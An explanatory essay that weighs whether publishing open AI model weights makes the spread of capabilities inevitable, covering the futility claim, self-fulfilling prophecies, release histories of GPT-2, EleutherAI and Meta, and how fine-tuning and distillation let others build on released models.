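# Whether open AI model releases make the spread of AI capabilities inevitable

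## The futility claim and how it could make itself true

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can run and modify, because its weights are available to download. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to answer requests. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are open-weight models. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, such as a chat app or a paid connection for other software. Anthropic's Claude models are closed. OpenAI's main products are also closed, but it published two open-weight models in August 2025. Open-weight models are usually not fully open source, because most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data private, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*.

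Nobody can take back published weights. The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, fix a flaw for every user at once, or switch the service off, but can do none of this once people have saved the weights to their own computers. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, a large public library of AI models, can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can post it somewhere else. Safeguards are also easy to remove. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points to thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced models on Hugging Face. Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 industry letter against restricting open weights, concedes that published weights are out of the developer's control. A developer can therefore reverse a decision to withhold a model, but not a decision to publish it.

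The usual reason for withholding a powerful model is that some people would use it to do harm, for instance in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons. The usual reply, the futility claim, is that withholding a model achieves little because somebody else will soon make equivalent capabilities public anyway. This claim gained force in July 2026, when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best US models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The form of the argument is older than AI. Memex's *Reactionary rhetoric* includes a 1991 passage in which the economist Albert Hirschman named the "futility thesis", the objection that a social reform will fail to "make a dent". This similarity doesn't count against the futility claim, since some reforms do fail in that way.

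Few people doubt that today's capabilities will be public eventually, but the futility claim needs them to be public *soon*. The common measure is the lag, the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open-weight one. Bengio and colleagues put the lag at about a year or a little less, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines 39 benchmarks. In August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander put it at about six months in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*.

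The futility claim should be understood as a claim that one developer's restraint delays the spread of a capability only slightly. That delay can differ from the average lag across the industry. If a firm has a model ready in January but keeps it closed, and a rival publishes an equivalent in April, the firm has delayed the spread by three months, whatever the average lag.

### The claim at full strength

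*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) makes a much better case for futility than the claim that secrets always get out. Someone who wants a withheld capability could build it independently, steal the weights, find a leaked copy, buy access through an intermediary, wait for a rival's release, or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In Commey's model, each route has its own rate, roughly the chance per unit of time that it succeeds, and the wait ends when the first one does. If the routes are independent, their rates add up. Several slow routes can therefore make for a short wait, and withholding closes only one other route, the developer's own release.

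The arithmetic is simple. Let *q* be how much the model would add to someone's capability and λ the combined rate at which that person finds a substitute. Then releasing the model today raises the person's expected capability at a later time *t* by

*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

which shrinks as the rate or the horizon grows. Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated adversaries is 0.95 a year, an average wait of about 1.05 years. At that rate, release adds 39 percent of the full uplift one year out, and 15 percent two years out.

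Withholding models can also do harm, which gives the futility claim its force. A state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal weights or distill a closed model, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software probably can't. If adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, restriction gives the adversaries a head start. Alexander reports that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI" is the popular form of this argument among supporters of open weights.

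Commey does not conclude that release is the better policy, partly because some people would misuse a powerful model if it were a free download but would never steal or distill one. Their rate is close to zero, so release gives them nearly the whole uplift. A theft by a foreign intelligence service would not help them unless the service shared the model, which is unlikely. Withholding is futile against these people only if somebody makes an equivalent model publicly available. A leak could do that, though as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights. In most cases another developer would have to decide to publish, so the futility claim in its strongest form is a forecast about what other developers will do.

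Even a short delay can be useful, depending on what people do with it. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who is neutral on open weights, thinks a six-month lead could give the developers of closed frontier models time to warn people about a danger and prepare for it, provided the closed models are themselves safe.

Commey's model holds λ constant over time, which is reasonable for judging a single release but leaves out the possibility that releases change λ. Suppose that publishing this year's model helps others build next year's, and λ doubles from 0.95 to 1.9. The uplift from releasing the next model, one year out, then falls from 39 percent to 15 percent. This makes the next model look much safer to publish, even though the model itself is just as dangerous.

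### The bank run

The American sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), described how a belief can bring about the facts that support it. In his example, set in 1932, the Last National Bank is in good health. One Wednesday an unusual crowd forms at the tellers' windows, and a rumor spreads that the bank is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings before the others do, and the lines draw in more depositors. No bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once, so the bank fails. Merton says such a prophecy begins with "a false definition of the situation", which leads people to act in ways that make it true. The people who spread the rumor can then cite the bank's failure as proof that they were right all along.

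Merton also mentions a war that two nations believe to be inevitable. Each sees the other's moves as "offensive" and responds with "defensive" moves of its own, and the stockpiles grow until war breaks out. The AI case would be similar. A developer expects a capability to be public within months, sees no point in holding back, and publishes. Others build on the release and catch up sooner than they otherwise would have. The forecast then appears accurate, but acting on it helped make it come true.

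Merton's definition is difficult to apply here because it requires the original belief to be false. Once developers have published a model, it is hard to show that the capability was not about to spread anyway. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Biggs (2011) replaces this requirement with a counterfactual test of whether the outcome would have been different if the people involved had believed something else. Merton had already used a similar test. White unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that Black workers were strikebreakers. This exclusion left many Black workers with little industrial work except strikebreaking. In industries where unions later let them in, Black strikebreakers all but disappeared.

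Biggs adds a second condition, that at least some of the people involved think their belief reflected the facts when it helped to create them. British drivers keep to the left because other British drivers do, but they know this, so driving on the left is a convention and not a self-fulfilling prophecy. Developers would also be following a convention if they published while openly saying that they did so because the others did, and that the others did so because of them. That convention might be easier to end than a self-fulfilling prophecy, since nobody would first have to be persuaded that they were mistaken.

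History offers limited support for the bank run as an example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Runs did force some sound banks to suspend withdrawals, but Biggs finds scant evidence that they often caused solvent banks to fail, even in the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's parable. The banks that failed already differed from the survivors before the panic, and large depositors, who knew more about a bank's finances, tended to stay with the solvent ones. An account of a self-fulfilling prophecy can be coherent and famous and still explain few real cases. Perhaps the developers who expect AI capabilities to spread quickly are right, for reasons that have nothing to do with them.

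### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People who call the spread of AI capabilities inevitable can have quite different things in mind.

According to the *inevitability thesis*, capabilities will spread whatever anyone believes. This requires at least one committed releaser, a developer that will publish its weights whatever the others do and can stay near the frontier without help from their releases. Chinese developers are the usual candidates. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, suggests that the arguments over open models may matter little if China's likely industrial policy prevails. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is less sure where that policy is going. Chinese open releases have continued since R1 in January 2025, and in July 2026 China's leader Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source. He also called for security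 and controllability in the same speech, and Webster thinks Beijing has yet to decide how to balance the two. If Beijing could still turn against open releases, "inevitable" is too strong a word even for Chinese developers, the best candidates.

According to the *self-fulfilling thesis*, capabilities spread quickly because developers expect them to and act accordingly. If the same developers had thought that restraint would delay the spread by two years, they would have held back, and much of that delay would have occurred.

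The *self-reinforcing thesis* does not depend on anyone believing the futility claim. A company might publish a model to sell more chips, attract researchers or hurt a competitor. Others can build on that model, so more groups can produce strong models, and some of them publish theirs too. This is a real feedback loop, but it fails Biggs's test for a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the company would have published regardless of what it expected its rivals to do.

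The three theses differ on what would happen if every developer became convinced tomorrow that withholding works. If the self-fulfilling thesis is right, releases would fall and capabilities would take longer to become public. If the self-reinforcing thesis is right, the change of mind would not slow the spread, but a law or market change that stopped releases would. If the inevitability thesis is right, no ordinary developer's restraint would matter much, whatever caused it. More than one thesis can be partly right. A capability might be bound to spread within five years and still do so three years early because developers assumed it would.

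### The loop in four links

The full sequence, which is called the loop from here on, runs as follows:

1. Developers expect a capability to be public soon, and so they publish.
2. Others use the published model as a starting point.
3. The new starting point shortens the lag.
4. The shorter lag weakens the case for withholding the next model, which returns the process to the first step.

The self-fulfilling thesis holds only if every link holds. The self-reinforcing thesis can hold without the first link, and perhaps without the fourth, if new starting points alone bring in enough new publishers.

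A developer's stated reasons are rather weak evidence that it released a model because it expected the capability to spread anyway. Biggs raises this problem about Merton's own main example, asking whether white Americans denied Black children good schools *because* they believed them inferior, or whether the belief excused something they wanted to do anyway. Similarly, "It will be public soon regardless" is a convenient claim for a company that profits from publishing. Decisions that change with expectations would be better evidence, such as a developer withholding a model while it thinks it has no close rivals and publishing once it learns that it has one. Developers that publish on the same schedule whatever their rivals are doing would count against the link between expectation and release. So would what Merton calls a "suicidal prophecy", a forecast that changes behavior in a way that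 makes the forecast wrong. For example, alarm about imminent diffusion could lead governments to restrict releases.

Strong models would confirm the link from release to new starting point if their makers began from published weights, trained on a published model's outputs or copied its published methods, and could not have got there as soon without it. A large number of derivatives, meaning models made by further training or adapting another model's weights, is not enough. Ten thousand versions that speak another language or refuse fewer requests would show that people use the model, but would be little evidence that anyone used it to reach the next level of capability. Alexander thinks people with an open-weight model today can use it but cannot improve it as a frontier laboratory would. Evidence that the leading open-weight developers train from scratch, or learn mainly from closed models,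 would also weaken the link.

In the loop, a new starting point leads to a shorter lag. A falling lag would fit this, but cheaper computing, published research or distillation from closed models could explain it equally well. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the US frontier, and distillation from closed models needs no open release. To confirm the link, one would want the lag to fall after particular releases, and to fall most among developers who built on them. A lag that stayed flat as releases accumulated would not refute the link, because closed developers can learn from open releases too. If a release moves both groups forward by four months, the lag stays the same but the public gets the capability four months earlier. The date at which a capability becomes public therefore matters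 as well as the lag.

A shorter lag between closed and open-weight models could weaken the case for withholding a new model. The evidence would come from how developers and regulators justify their decisions. Many of them consider marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A release would confirm the effect if its developer approved it because similar models were already public, and would have rejected it otherwise. The effect would not occur if a developer judged each model against a fixed limit, however short the lag became. A shorter lag could also strengthen the case for withholding, since it leaves less time to prepare defenses and might persuade a cautious developer to preserve whatever time remains. Even if open-weight models are only three months behind, the newest closed model can do things that no public model can do yet,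 so its developer can't justify publishing it by pointing to an equivalent that is already out.

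## Whether expecting diffusion has led developers to release

The futility claim affects a decision if the developer would have decided differently without it. If the developer would have published anyway, the claim is only a justification. A belief can affect a decision without being the motive for it. Suppose a company wants to publish a model to win customers, hesitates because people might misuse it, and stops hesitating because it expects a rival to publish soon. Its motive is to win customers, but it would not have published without believing the futility claim.

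The best clues to which it did are the order of events and whether developers changed course when their expectations changed.

### GPT-2

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published a small version and a technical paper, but withheld the full model, the training code and the data, even though it expected the capability to spread anyway. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement, acknowledges that some researchers could reproduce and publish the results. OpenAI hoped that fewer groups would do so at first, which would give the field time to discuss the consequences.

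Over the next nine months OpenAI published larger and larger versions, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*.

| 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had published | What others had done |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Nobody had published an equivalent of the full model |
| May | 355 million | Two other developers held back their own largest models |
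| August | 774 million | Two students published a replica of the full model later that month |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Other developers had published larger models |

The May release is the best evidence that expected diffusion influenced OpenAI. Until then its position had been to withhold the model, and MIT Technology Review dates the switch to a "staged release" to that month. OpenAI said that many groups could already train something comparable to the 355-million-parameter version, and that this had informed its decision. It said it had also considered how likely others were to publish, and when. It withheld the two larger versions, which were harder to match. But OpenAI also thought the 355-million version was much less open to misuse than the full model, so it might have made the same choice for that reason alone.

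By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model. Hugging Face kept its large model private, as did the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which had built a similar model called Grover. AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, published only a version the same size as the GPT-2 and Grover models already public. These cases show that restraint can spread and that developers who can build a model won't necessarily publish it. But AI21's choice also suggests that each release may make others feel free to publish models up to the same level.

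Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter replica of OpenAI's model and announced a plan to release it, but changed course after talking with other researchers. The replica turned out to be poor. It scored 109 on one word-prediction test, where lower scores are better, against less than 9 for OpenAI's model, although Leahy had used at least as much hardware. In *Addendum*, Leahy nevertheless worried that someone could use the replica as a "shortcut" to a stronger model and save a good deal of computing. This worry that a release would help others catch up, as in the loop, was a reason to hold back.

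Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published a replication of OpenAI's GPT-2. They had no previous experience with language models, and estimated that training the model from scratch with their code would cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, reported results similar to OpenAI's on most datasets. They defended the release by arguing that "our replication efforts are not unique" and that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. They also wanted to let others build on the model and to show that OpenAI was wrong to rely on GPT-2 being hard to copy.

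The belief that withholding the model was futile probably influenced the students' decision, since they released it largely to disprove OpenAI's assumption. Their release is also the closest thing in the GPT-2 story to a self-fulfilling prophecy. They were right that other groups could train such a model, but the groups OpenAI knew of were not publishing theirs. The full-sized model became public that August because the two students, who expected it to spread anyway, released it.

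However, the students' belief could hasten the release by a few months at most, since OpenAI already planned to publish the full model within that time and other developers released larger ones that fall. Models of GPT-2's class would almost certainly have become widely available eventually. By 2024 anyone could train one from scratch for about $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

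Gokaslan and colleagues built their replica by adapting the public code for Grover and keeping most of its settings, rather than starting from the weights of OpenAI's smaller models. They rebuilt the training data, which consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, from the description in OpenAI's paper. From the small GPT-2 release they took only the encoder, the tool that splits text into pieces for the model to process. The incident record at AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, likewise attributes the replication to information OpenAI had published and to open-source components. OpenAI's experiment was a poor test of whether withholding works because the company withheld the weights but published much of the method.

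When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it gave several reasons. Researchers could use the model to build better detectors, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A survey by its partners at Cornell University had also found the full model's text only slightly more convincing than that of the version released in August, with a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. The August release thus helped justify the November one, because it made the full model seem to add little risk. Solaiman and colleagues also argued that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released a smaller version, and motivated people could replicate the rest.

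Even so, the Brown replica probably did not cause the November release. OpenAI had announced its release plan in August, before the students published, and had said that misuse or a partner's findings might change it. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) again attributed the decision to the lack of significant misuse and did not mention replication. Companies can revise their reasons in hindsight, but the August plan supports this explanation. Expected replication seems to have influenced which model sizes OpenAI published in the spring, but by the fall it seems to have been only a supporting argument.

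OpenAI's later decisions are less consistent with the idea that expecting diffusion leads to release. In 2020 it offered GPT-3, a much more capable model, only through a paid service, so that it could earn revenue and respond to misuse. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI predicted that the capabilities of then-current frontier models would eventually "proliferate widely", but it still defended keeping its flagship models closed, which had recently let it cut off state-backed hackers. It responded to the prospect of diffusion by preparing for it, for instance by giving operators of critical infrastructure early access so that they could strengthen their defenses.

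OpenAI did not publish another open-weight language model until August 2025. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the company planned the release because customers wanted models they could customize and run themselves (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's risk study for the release compared the model with open-weight models already available, but Lightcap's explanation was not about what rivals would do.

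### EleutherAI

EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, formed in July 2020 to build and publish a replica of GPT-3 (*EleutherAI*, 2022). Its 2021 essay *Why Release a Large Language Model?* argued that trying to keep the technology from bad actors was "futile". The essay estimated that more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 was done the moment OpenAI published the paper, which showed that simply making a known design bigger worked. OpenAI itself had estimated its lead at about six months at best. Several well-funded developers had since built similar models, and the essay argued that if volunteers with donated computing could do it too, "just about anyone" could.

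The claim about the paper has some support. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, studied how models like GPT-3 spread and found that publicity about GPT-3's capabilities sped up the process most. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers and computers, so they seem to have lacked only the knowledge that such models were so useful. But sponsored computing ranked second, and most people have no sponsor. EleutherAI itself never matched GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. Its largest replica, published more than a year and a half after GPT-3, had 20 billion. The well-funded developers EleutherAI listed had shown that they could build such models, but this did not mean they would publish them.

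The argument also depends on who causes the harm. EleutherAI assumed that the most dangerous 1 percent of bad actors would cause more than 99 percent of the damage, and that these people would get the technology regardless. If so, the casual misusers in Commey's model, who would download an AI model but never build or steal one, account for little of the harm. But if they cause a substantial share, withholding models could still prevent much of it. EleutherAI offered no evidence for its assumption, even though its argument depends mostly on it.

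The futility claim was not EleutherAI's original reason for building a public GPT-3. The group had been working toward one since its founding, and wrote the essay in response to people who had raised safety concerns. The essay's main argument was that safety researchers needed access to large models. In a statement to the US Senate, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI similarly said that the group's founders thought OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3 was stifling research. They built a public version because they thought there might not be one otherwise, which is almost the opposite of the futility claim. People who expected GPT-3 to become public soon would have had little reason to spend their free time replicating it.

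EleutherAI ruled out releasing a "truly unprecedentedly large model", such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. It was confident that models of GPT-3's size were not catastrophically dangerous, because GPT-3 had existed for some time without causing a catastrophe. GPT-3's existence may well have influenced its decision to release for this reason. But this is an argument that the model was safe, and it would hold even if nobody else ever intended to publish a similar model.

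### Meta

Meta published its first Llama model in February 2023. According to GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up*, the AI scientist Yann LeCun proposed the release, and Meta's lawyers warned that it could attract regulators. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sided with LeCun because Meta urgently needed talent, publicity and investor interest. The article does not cite what other developers might publish as a reason for the release.

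In his July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg made the futility claim, arguing that closing American models would not keep them from China because rival states are good at espionage, a model's weights fit on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are not secure enough to stop the theft. Even if that is right, casual misusers could not use a stolen model that stayed secret. Poor security is also a reason to improve security, an option missing from his argument for publishing.

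Another forecast in the letter may have mattered more. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes Zuckerberg's expectation that AI would stay so competitive that publishing any one model would not give away a massive advantage over the next best. This forecast concerns Meta's competitive position rather than the danger to the public. If Meta had expected to stay two years ahead of everyone, it would have given up a much larger advantage by releasing its models. Expecting diffusion can therefore encourage a developer to release a model even when it isn't worried about misuse at all.

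Zuckerberg's safety argument did not depend on the claim that withholding models is futile. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) points out that he could have argued that the benefits of open models outweigh a small added risk. He went further and claimed that open models are safer than closed ones. Anyone who believes that should publish even if every other developer keeps its models closed. The letter also came more than a year after the first Llama release, so it was defending an existing policy.

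Meta's later actions also suggest that something else drove its decisions. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 made the futility claim more plausible, which should have made Meta more willing to publish if it was acting on that claim. But that July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported. Over the following year, Meta mixed open releases with proprietary ones, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026).

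In August 2026 Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough for a laptop, and announced that it would also publish the weights of its more advanced Muse Spark 1.2. In an accompanying essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg presented the spread of AI innovations as inevitable, writing that rivals copy and absorb them "within months". He also called restrictions on foreign open models ineffective, and expected physical materials to be easier to control than the spread of knowledge.

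But Zuckerberg called even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", warned against slowing American releases by a month, and supported export controls on chips because they slow foreign developers. He also wanted the government to see new models early so that it could fix weaknesses in critical systems. It is hard to hold these views and still dismiss withholding a model because it delays the spread of capabilities by only a few months, when those months could also matter to a hospital trying to patch its software.

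Zuckerberg's main argument in 2026 was about power. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing. Someone with that worry has more reason to release a model if nobody else will. Meta said the timing was due to its new research division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, now being up and running. Nolan adds that Meta may also have wanted to regain momentum after some disappointing models, reassure investors and win political support.

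In Meta's case, then, the futility claim looks mostly like a justification, which fits the self-reinforcing thesis better than the self-fulfilling one.

### The habit of releasing

Some critics of open weights worry more about the habit of publishing than about any current model. A company may spend years telling customers, recruits and lawmakers that openness is good in general. When it eventually builds a model that is too dangerous to publish, it could find stopping much harder than a company that had said from the start where it would stop. This habit could keep releases coming even if nobody believed that withholding models was futile.

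By November 2019 other developers had published models larger than GPT-2, but OpenAI continued with its original plan for a staged release. It published the last GPT-2 model partly to complete that process and give the AI community a test case of a full staged release.

The broader record suggests that expecting diffusion has not kept developers releasing models. After GPT-2, OpenAI went nearly six years without publishing the weights of another language model. Meta promoted Llama for more than two years before it began to pull back from open releases. But both companies had commercial reasons to change course, since OpenAI had a service to sell and Meta's rivals were earning more from closed models. A harder test would be whether a company whose business depends on open releases would withhold a model it thought was too dangerous.

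If a company with a history of open releases published a model with a capability that it had earlier said would rule out release, and explained that its users expected openness, that would be strong evidence that it was releasing models out of habit. It would also be strong evidence if a developer kept loosening its rule for when to stop releasing models as its models approached the limit. If a developer with a long record of open releases held back a model at a limit it had set in advance, despite a real disadvantage to itself, that would be evidence against the worry that habit drives releases.

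These tests need developers to state in advance limits that could plausibly stop a release. EleutherAI's example of a quadrillion parameters was more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, and its underlying standard, that a model be unprecedented, loosens whenever someone else builds a bigger one. Zuckerberg promised in 2025 to be careful but named no limit. Meta's 2026 plan is more testable because it gives the company's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. If the directors ever stop a release that Zuckerberg wants, that will show that Meta's habit of publishing can be broken.

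## How a released model becomes the starting point for others

Once a developer publishes a model, other people can train its weights further, use its outputs to teach a different model, or copy its design and train their own version. Only further training requires the weights. Teaching another model requires just the outputs, though the weights help, and copying a design requires only a good description, as the two Brown students showed when they replicated GPT-2. So a developer that keeps its weights private can still give others a good deal to work with.

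### Further training

A language model starts as a huge collection of random numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous amount of text, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. For the strongest models, this can take thousands of specialized chips, several months and tens of millions of dollars, according to *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025). Anyone who downloads the finished weights can skip pretraining and go straight to fine-tuning, which continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, often 10,000 to 100,000, at a fraction of the cost.

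Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory because the training software stores extra numbers for each one. Fine-tuning GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, took about 1.2 terabytes. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) cut this to 350 gigabytes by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on called a low-rank adapter.

The weights in one part of a model form a grid of numbers, or matrix, *W*₀. The adapter consists of two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*, and the adapted model uses

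*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 parameters. A rank-16 adapter for it consists of two smaller matrices, *B* with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and *A* with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, which together have 131,072 parameters, 0.8 percent as many. *B* starts as all zeros, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original. Training then changes only *B* and *A*. Afterwards the developer can permanently add the product *BA* to the original matrix, *W*₀, and the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

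A rank-16 adapter can change the matrix in at most 16 independent directions, while full fine-tuning can change it in up to 4,096. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task takes only a few directions. In their tests, which included judging whether one sentence follows from another and turning questions into database queries, adapters did about as well as full fine-tuning or better. One adapter for GPT-3 took up 35 megabytes, against 350 gigabytes for a full copy of the model, so a hundred specialized versions would need barely more storage than one. Hu and colleagues expected harder tasks to need more trainable parameters, though.

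Adapters also don't shrink the model they modify, because anyone who trains or runs an adapter still has to load the original weights. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes.

The released weights contain nearly everything the model learned in training, including abilities the recipient could never have afforded to produce. They don't include the training data or the experience of pretraining a model of that size, which the recipient would need to build the next one.

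Composer 2, a programming model that the US company Cursor launched in March 2026, shows how much additional training can improve a released model. Cursor started from the weights of Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model with 1.04 trillion parameters. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued pretraining on a large body of text, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. On Cursor's own benchmark, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0, Composer 2 scored 61.3, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, one of the strongest closed models at the time, scored 63.9.

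Cursor drew that benchmark from its own engineers' work and trained Composer 2 in a close copy of its own product, so one would expect the gain to be largest there. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs, is much less clear. Composer 2 scored 73.7, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 when Cursor tested it and 73.0 when Moonshot did. Still, the training seems to have done more than make the model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, which some researchers argue is mostly what reinforcement learning does. Cursor found that Composer 2's average score and its best result out of several attempts both rose, whereas greater reliability alone should have raised only the average.

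Building on Moonshot's Kimi base was still expensive for Cursor, which retrained all of the weights, not just an adapter, and used chips in three regions. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that, according to a Cursor employee, only about a quarter of the pretraining came from the Kimi base. Two months later, Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same base and said 85 percent of the computing went into its own additional training, as The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports. If the remaining 15 percent is Moonshot's share, the published weights saved Cursor a fairly small part of the total computing. They may have saved it a larger part of the time, since Cursor didn't have to work out how to pretrain a trillion-parameter model before starting on the part it was good at.

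Independent testing supported the result. Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Harvey, a US legal AI company, did something similar with Kimi K3. It trained its model Tenet in about 1,750 simulated legal work environments, and Tenet then fully completed nearly twice as many complex legal tasks as K3. Wu (2026) reports these figures from Harvey in *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, an article for China's state news agency on how foreign companies use Chinese models. The pattern goes back to the first LLaMA models. Habibi notes that WizardCoder and MathCoder, both built on LLaMA, came close to GPT-4 or slightly beat it on a coding test and a mathematics test respectively, though GPT-4 was far ahead of LLaMA itself on both. In each case, further training brought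 a published model close to the frontier in one field, which is much easier than catching up in every field.

It's less clear that these companies needed the weights to be *public*. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a hosting company as part of an "authorized commercial partnership". Harvey's training took about two months, but K3's weights had been out for less than four weeks when Chen (2026) reported on Tenet in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*. Harvey presumably started with another model or had early access to K3. A developer could license its weights to a few such companies without publishing them. But an open release lets a company test a model before negotiating with its developer, and Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after testing candidate base models itself.

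### Distillation

Distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model, can transfer abilities between models of different sizes and designs. Developers can train a 32-billion-parameter model on the output of a 671-billion-parameter model, even though they can't load the larger model's weights into the smaller one.

At each point in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The most thorough kind of distillation trains the student to match all of these probabilities. If the teacher gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the student gives it *s*(*v*), the loss at that point, meaning the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

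Σ *p*(*v*) × log( *p*(*v*) / *s*(*v*) )

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the student agrees with the teacher about every token, and it grows when the student gives too little probability to tokens that the teacher thinks likely. Suppose only three tokens are possible. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is then about 0.085, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring it down.

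In the simpler version, the teacher writes some text and the student learns to predict it, just as in ordinary fine-tuning. If the teacher wrote token *y*, the loss is

−log *s*(*y*)

The student now trains only on the token the teacher picked, which in the example is the first token about 70 percent of the time. Averaged over many samples, the loss is about 0.887, the earlier 0.085 plus 0.802 for the teacher's uncertainty. The student can't reduce the 0.802, so both methods push it toward the same probabilities. But a sampled token contains much less information than a full list of probabilities, so the student generally needs more text to learn the same thing.

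Open weights make both versions of distillation easier. Someone who runs the teacher on their own machines can see the probability it gives every token at every position, while a closed service typically returns only the text, or the probabilities of a few top tokens. Even when the student learns only from the teacher's text, the owner of a closed service can limit how much text a customer generates, hide the model's reasoning, forbid customers to train competing models, or close the account of anyone who tries. With a downloaded teacher, the only hard limit is the computing the user can pay for. The license may still set conditions, but the developer will have trouble enforcing them against people it can't see.

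Having all the probabilities is a limited advantage, because matching them is straightforward only if teacher and student split text into the same tokens, and models from different developers usually don't. Sampled text is therefore the usual choice for moving abilities from one company's model to another's. Cursor used probability matching *within* Composer 2, to train some extra layers that make the model run faster.

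Developers can also train an openly released model to imitate a closed one, as people discovered in early 2023. Meta had offered the weights of LLaMA only to researchers who applied, but about a week after the announcement someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. LLaMA continued text well but followed instructions poorly. On March 13, a team at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The team spent less than $500 to have one of OpenAI's closed models, text-davinci-003, write 52,000 examples of instructions and responses. It then spent less than $100 fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, on those examples. In the team's blind comparison of the two models' answers, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times.

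Stanford published the data and code but held back Alpaca's weights until it had Meta's permission. This made little difference to anyone who had the leaked LLaMA weights. Within days, a volunteer published code that used a low-rank adapter to train a similar model in a few hours on a single gaming graphics card.

Alpaca wasn't really as good as OpenAI's model, though. The comparison used mostly short, everyday requests. Later in 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained models to imitate ChatGPT and found that they learned its confident style but little of its factual knowledge or problem-solving ability, except on tasks that the training examples covered well. Starting from a better base model helped much more than adding imitation data. So Meta's weights probably contributed more to Alpaca than OpenAI's outputs did.

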